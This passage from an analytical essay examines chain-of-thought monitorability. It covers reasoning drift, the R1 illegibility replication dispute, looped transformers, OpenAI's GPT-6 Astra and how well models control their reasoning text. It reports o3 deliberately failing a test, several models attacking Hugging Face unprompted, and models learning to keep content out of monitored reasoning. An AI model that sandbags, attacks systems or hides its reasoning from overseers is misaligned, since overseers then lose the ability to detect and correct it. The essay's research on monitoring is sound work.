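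Until someone runs these tests, reading the reasoning of more models will help less than it seems to. Suppose that a model not trained for readable reasoning has a 20% chance of staying readable if drift is the default and an 80% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that 70% of developers train for readable reasoning without disclosing it, and that this training always works. The chance that a given model is readable is then 76% if drift is the default (the 70%, plus a fifth of the other 30%) and 94% if it isn't. One readable model favours nostalgebraist's view by only about 1.24 to 1, and five from different developers favour it by about 2.9 to 1. If all five developers had proved that they hadn't trained for readable reasoning, the five models would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

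Under these assumptions, an unreadable model is stronger evidence than a readable one. The chance that a model is unreadable is 24% if drift is the default and 6% if it isn't, so one unreadable model favours Schoen's view by 4 to 1 and slightly outweighs the five readable ones combined. This may be why two careful readers can look at the same models and each think the evidence supports their view. The numbers are invented, though, and o3 shows that training on the reasoning doesn't always make it readable. Model families also aren't fully independent, since developers can train one company's model on another's output.

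Outside readers also see only part of the text. OpenAI publishes excerpts of its models' reasoning. Some commenters who compared them thought GPT-5's reasoning looked much like o3's, but Schoen describes the newer models as considerably more conventional. Anthropic has shown Claude's reasoning more fully, but it said that for Claude 4 it summarised especially long chains, about 5% of the total, and a clipped or drifting style would be most likely to appear in those.

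Models are also getting better at controlling how their reasoning is written. OpenAI asked its models to write their chains of thought in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. A model with that much control could write tidy English because it has learned that readers prefer it, even if no reward depended on the text. Tidy reasoning would then be even weaker evidence of what outcome reward does by default.

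### Does the odd text do any work?

If strange text helped models reach the right answer, training would tend to keep it. The most quoted evidence that it does help is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper by a researcher who writes online as Jozdien. The paper reports that R1, R1-Zero and the Qwen model QwQ often wrote nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters before giving a clear answer, while Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Harder questions produced more illegible text. When Jozdien cut off the reasoning where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%.

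That test doesn't settle the matter, because cutting off a chain of thought also removes any sensible steps that come later and makes the model answer before it has finished. The drop shows that something after the cut was useful, but it doesn't show that the nonsense was useful.

There was also a problem with how the models were run. R1's weights are public, so many companies offer access to it, and Jozdien had used Targon. nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) repeated the R1 experiment with another company, Novita. Both runs used 100 difficult science questions with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow.

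| | Targon (original run) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

R1's reasoning was much more readable, and its answers more accurate, when Novita ran the model than when Targon did. The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's reasoning had been worst, with 78% of Targon's answers wrong compared with 48% of Novita's. The most likely explanation is a fault in how Targon ran the model, which would have both garbled the reasoning and made the answers less accurate. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so nobody can check either company's results against an official version.

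Jozdien accepted the criticism and said the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. R1 is therefore no longer a clear example of a model that writes gibberish, and this weakens the case that illegibility is widespread. The criticism doesn't apply to R1-Zero's language mixing, which DeepSeek observed in its own model.

The repeat is also weaker evidence about training than the table might suggest. If a software fault damaged both the text and the answers, their getting worse together doesn't show how unreadable text affects answers when the model is running correctly. Jozdien pointed out that illegible reasoning could be better than no reasoning but worse than the legible reasoning the model might have written instead. nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the gibberish was no better than legible text, which is the comparison that matters for selection.

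Another part of Jozdien's paper comes closer to making that comparison. It took 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible attempts were more often correct. On many individual questions, legibility correlated with either success or failure, but across all the questions there was very little correlation. If the result holds up, the covariance between legibility and reward in a finished model is close to zero, as it would be if the drift claim were true. An advantage could still have existed earlier in training and disappeared before the model was finished.

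For o3, the answer is probably different for its repetitive loops than for its unusual terms. nostalgebraist found a chain of thought that repeats the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, and the later copies seem to add nothing. Schoen agrees that such loops do nothing, but maintains that some of o3's terms are useful to the model even though they are opaque to people. "Watchers" could easily be one of these terms, since it has a fairly consistent meaning once a reader has worked it out.

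Many passages fall in between. Schoen quotes one in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the forum version of the post about o3's training. In it, o3 is deciding whether to fail a test on purpose and writes "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". The sentence still makes sense without "overshadow parted illusions", and the argument continues as before. Those three words may be filler, or they may mark a change of mind, as "wait" or "actually" would in a person's notes.

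Schoen worries more about the rest of that passage, most of which is in recognisable English. The model goes back and forth over what the test's designers want, and finally does badly on purpose to show its cunning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell directly from the text why the model made such choices. Schoen thinks the reasoning is so long and roundabout that it fits many conflicting explanations, and that replacing every "watchers" with "grader" would not change this.

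## What developers' choices of architecture and training select for

Training changes how one model behaves, but developers also choose between models. Before a large training run, they compare candidate networks, datasets and training recipes, and build the next system from whichever gives the best results for its cost. If they don't also compare how legible each model's reasoning is, this selection works like an outcome reward applied to whole designs. Developers will adopt a design that does more of its reasoning without writing it down if it performs better, even if none of them wants an opaque model.

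Selection among designs can act much faster than selection within a run. In the earlier table, opaque attempts with a one-point advantage took about 111 rounds to grow from 10% to half of all attempts. A developer who tests two designs and keeps the better one switches completely in one step. Measurement error provides only a little protection. If each design's score has a standard error of one point, a design that is truly one point better still wins the comparison about 76% of the time.

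The advantage can be much bigger than one point. In a looped Transformer, also called a network with recurrent depth, each token goes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies finding that such networks can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If a network stores 100 layers and runs 25 of them five times, each token passes through 200 layers (75 + 25 × 5). The model can then do about twice as many dependent steps before it has to put anything into words, which weakens the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text.

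A more radical proposal would remove that requirement. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a network that carries its final internal state from each token to the next. After *t* tokens, the longest path runs through *t* × *L* blocks of layers, where *L* is the number of blocks in the part of the network that repeats. With 40 blocks and 1,000 tokens, the path runs through 40,000 blocks in a row, and none of the intermediate results has to appear in the text. Zhang notes that gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established", so developers don't yet have a performance reason to adopt it.

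### Solving problems without writing

In a November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability. One is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought. A model that can solve harder problems this way gives an overseer less to read.

OpenAI found that this ability improves as the pretrained model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

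perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. The expression inside the brackets is the pretraining loss, here ln 8, or about 2.08. Raising the probability to 1/7 lowers the perplexity to 7 and the loss to about 1.95. Pretraining minimises this loss, so nearly everything developers do to improve pretraining lowers it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without writing. Newer models also tend to be larger and to have better data, so a correlation between models can't show that perplexity itself is responsible. But there is a plausible mechanism. People often publish answers without their working. To predict the "22" that follows 91*a* + 101 = 2103 in an answer key,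 a network has to solve the equation internally. Pretraining therefore rewards mental arithmetic before any reinforcement learning begins.

Some of the recent loss of monitorability may come from pretraining and architecture rather than outcome reward. Pretraining scores the prediction of every token and doesn't judge a finished task. OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and developers choose the architecture before training starts.

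The largest reported jump came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for UK AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that monitorability is weakening in some respects "faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures for mathematics. Without writing any working, Astra solved contest problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

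That increase may be overstated. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its system card included a result from an earlier version of the AISI test. According to the card, quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, AISI had little time for testing and warned that contamination might have inflated the result, meaning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the September figure at about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes that Astra's general ability would have suggested.

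The time a student needs to solve a problem is also a rough guide to how much reasoning a model can hide. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because the trick is hard to spot, and a network that recognises the trick may need few steps after that. Skill at contest maths may not carry over to planning a theft of data over several days. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when it is free to, but Astra does seem to write less in practice, as its system card showed.

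### Control over the reasoning text

OpenAI's other proxy is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the wording of its chain of thought. A model that can avoid the word "triangle" on request might also be able to avoid words that would reveal cheating.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results. It tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks from existing tests, adding an instruction to each, such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to end every sentence with a certain word. Depending on the model, they followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised these rates only slightly.

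Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths, the control score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. In late 2025, OpenAI had similarly found no sign that reinforcement learning was degrading monitorability.

Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the March study, said that control had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The November study also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control.

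The March and November findings needn't conflict, because "reinforcement learning" covers very different kinds of training. Training a small model on maths gives it no incentive to control how it words its reasoning. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that newer models learn in more complex settings, where their reasoning is mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages. A model that learns to control what it writes to others may then learn to control its reasoning too, much as the effects of penalties on outputs spread to the reasoning in the smaller experiments. If so, the extra control more likely comes from supervising outputs than from rewarding correct results.

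Pachocki gives two further reasons why OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". Models are becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable without a chain of thought.

Following a user's instruction is only a proxy for the behaviour that worries overseers. The March study describes a preferable test, which would check whether models that pursue bad goals of their own accord can keep those goals out of the text. It also warns that its narrow set of instructions might give too high or too low an estimate. AISI ran a related test in which models had to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models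 leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

The longer a model's text, the more chances it has to slip. If a model gets through 1,000 tokens without a slip 60.9% of the time, and slips are equally likely at any point, it would get through 10,000 tokens only 0.7% of the time. But a model that can solve more of a task without writing can keep its text short, which gives it fewer chances to slip. The problems measured by the two proxies therefore make each other worse, and Korbak reported that the proxies have risen together over several generations of OpenAI's models.

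### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model, citing a person with knowledge of its development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

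Pachocki replied that the reporting was "confused" and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, released in 2023. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that he did not deny the use of recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible.

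| Claim about Astra | Who made it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information, from an unnamed source | Pachocki did not deny it; staff reportedly said that its use was limited |
| It reasons in an internal language instead of words | Some early reactions online | False |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Public statement, with few details of the design |
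| It is harder to monitor than the previous model | OpenAI | Confirmed at launch |
| Recurrent depth caused much of that loss | Some outside critics | The effect was small; greater capability was the main cause |

Some critics softened their views after Pachocki's statement. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had feared that nobody would be able to read future models' reasoning, but then called the clarification great news because the increase in unwritten reasoning seemed minor.

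A twofold difference in depth could still matter. In He and colleagues' small Transformers, four times as many layers let a model track about fourteen times as many rearrangements without writing anything out. That was one artificial task, and doubling the depth may do far less for a large model's everyday work, but the result shows that we can't assume a small change in depth has a small effect.

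Sebastian Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, examined whether looping explains the model's shorter reasoning. A Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, summarises the answer as no. On this view, a stronger model needs less written reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable.

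Raschka's comparison shows that reasoning can get shorter without looping, but it doesn't show that shorter reasoning is harmless. Monitors got less information from Astra mainly because it wrote less, whatever the reason for that was.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues instead that capability can't explain everything. The decline was larger than the trend across earlier models would predict, and apparently nobody had forecast it. The commentary suggests several possible causes besides recurrent depth. OpenAI could have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, as Anthropic did. The pretraining data may also now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. None of this shows which cause was responsible, and one model's departure from a trend is weak evidence. A better test would train two versions of a model on the same data, one with recurrent depth and one without,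 and compare them at equal capability.

### Opacity for its own sake or alongside capability

Most of this evidence suggests that developers select for capability, and that opacity is a side effect. They lower perplexity because it makes models better, and would presumably still do so if it had no effect on how much models write.

But opacity is tied to capability more tightly here than colour is to size in Sober's toy. A manufacturer could paint the small balls white and they would still fall to the bottom. When a model saves money by not writing out its reasoning, the saving comes from omitting the text a developer would need to monitor it, so the developer can get that text back only by paying for it. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations suggest doing this by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, which gives similar performance and makes the model easier to monitor but takes more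 computation.

Opacity itself can also benefit a developer. Competitors can train their own models on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation, and they learn more if those outputs include the reasoning. Kahn notes that obscuring part of the reasoning makes a model harder to copy in this way. But a company can hide its model's reasoning from competitors and still read it internally, so the incentive to prevent copying favours secrecy more than opaque designs. OpenAI has hidden the full chain of thought from users since o1. Pachocki says the main reason was to avoid pressure to supervise the text, and gives distillation as a secondary reason.

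One pattern in Astra's results could be evidence of selection against revealing text. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitorability fell mostly in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions or health advice. If Astra wrote less only because it was more capable, the loss should depend on how much reasoning a task needs, not on how incriminating the reasoning is. But the commentary also reports that the results varied with how much a task depended on written reasoning, and that greater capability could still be the underlying cause. Korbak said OpenAI believes that direct pressure on the chain of thought played no part.

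### Competition and end-to-end training

Ought's 2022 essay predicted that developers would train systems end to end even though the components would lose the meanings people gave them. The chain of thought is one component that still has such a meaning. If developers replace some of it with repeated passes through the model's layers, training can optimize the connection between passes directly for results.

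Competition makes this hard for one company to resist. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, made the same point to Pachocki. If more looping is more profitable, a company that stops at a factor of two gives its competitors an advantage.

The history of reasoning models is a partial counterexample. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI found it could train models to form their own chains of thought, and that this unlocked abilities they already had. Other companies adopted the approach because it worked, so competition spread models that wrote much more of their reasoning in words. This helped overseers, though nobody had selected for legibility. End-to-end training can therefore favour readable text when text is the best working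 memory available, but it may stop doing so if someone finds a better working memory that is practical to train. One researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* thought that training difficulties made very deep loops unlikely in Astra, but this engineering obstacle may not last.

### Who pays for legibility

Developers consider more than test scores when they choose designs. Customers have reasons to want systems they can check, especially for work in finance or critical infrastructure. UK AISI lists ordinary mistakes among the problems monitoring can catch, so legibility is useful even to a customer with no interest in AI safety.

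Reading a model's chain of thought also helps developers find out what went wrong. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. A company that can't investigate such failures may have to delay its next model. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring.

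Regulation adds another incentive. A 2025 paper by Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are, and to consider this when choosing a design. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice turns that request into a filing to the EU's AI Office. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them, because accountability depends on that ability.

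Developers do have these incentives, but they don't receive all the benefits of legibility. Suppose an opaque design saves a company $100 million a year and costs it $60 million in slower debugging and lost customers. It also causes other people $200 million of harm that someone could have prevented with a readable model. The company gains $40 million by switching, but society as a whole loses $160 million. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this argument without the numbers and concludes that companies will by default give up too much monitorability.

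With a shared limit, a company that kept its models legible would no longer lose ground to those that didn't. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard with precise technical specifications, and Pachocki has called for mandatory safety requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI has promised in Astra's system card not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises, but it hasn't given a figure for that limit.

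Developers could also include legibility in the score they use to compare designs and training recipes. Anwar and colleagues' training method makes this more practical, because it can improve the legibility of a model that does well on everything else. The method made the compressed and deceptive models described earlier more monitorable, as well as a model whose reasoning had become less informative after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. However, because it works on written reasoning, it can encourage a model to write down more of what it is doing but can't make the passes inside a loop readable.
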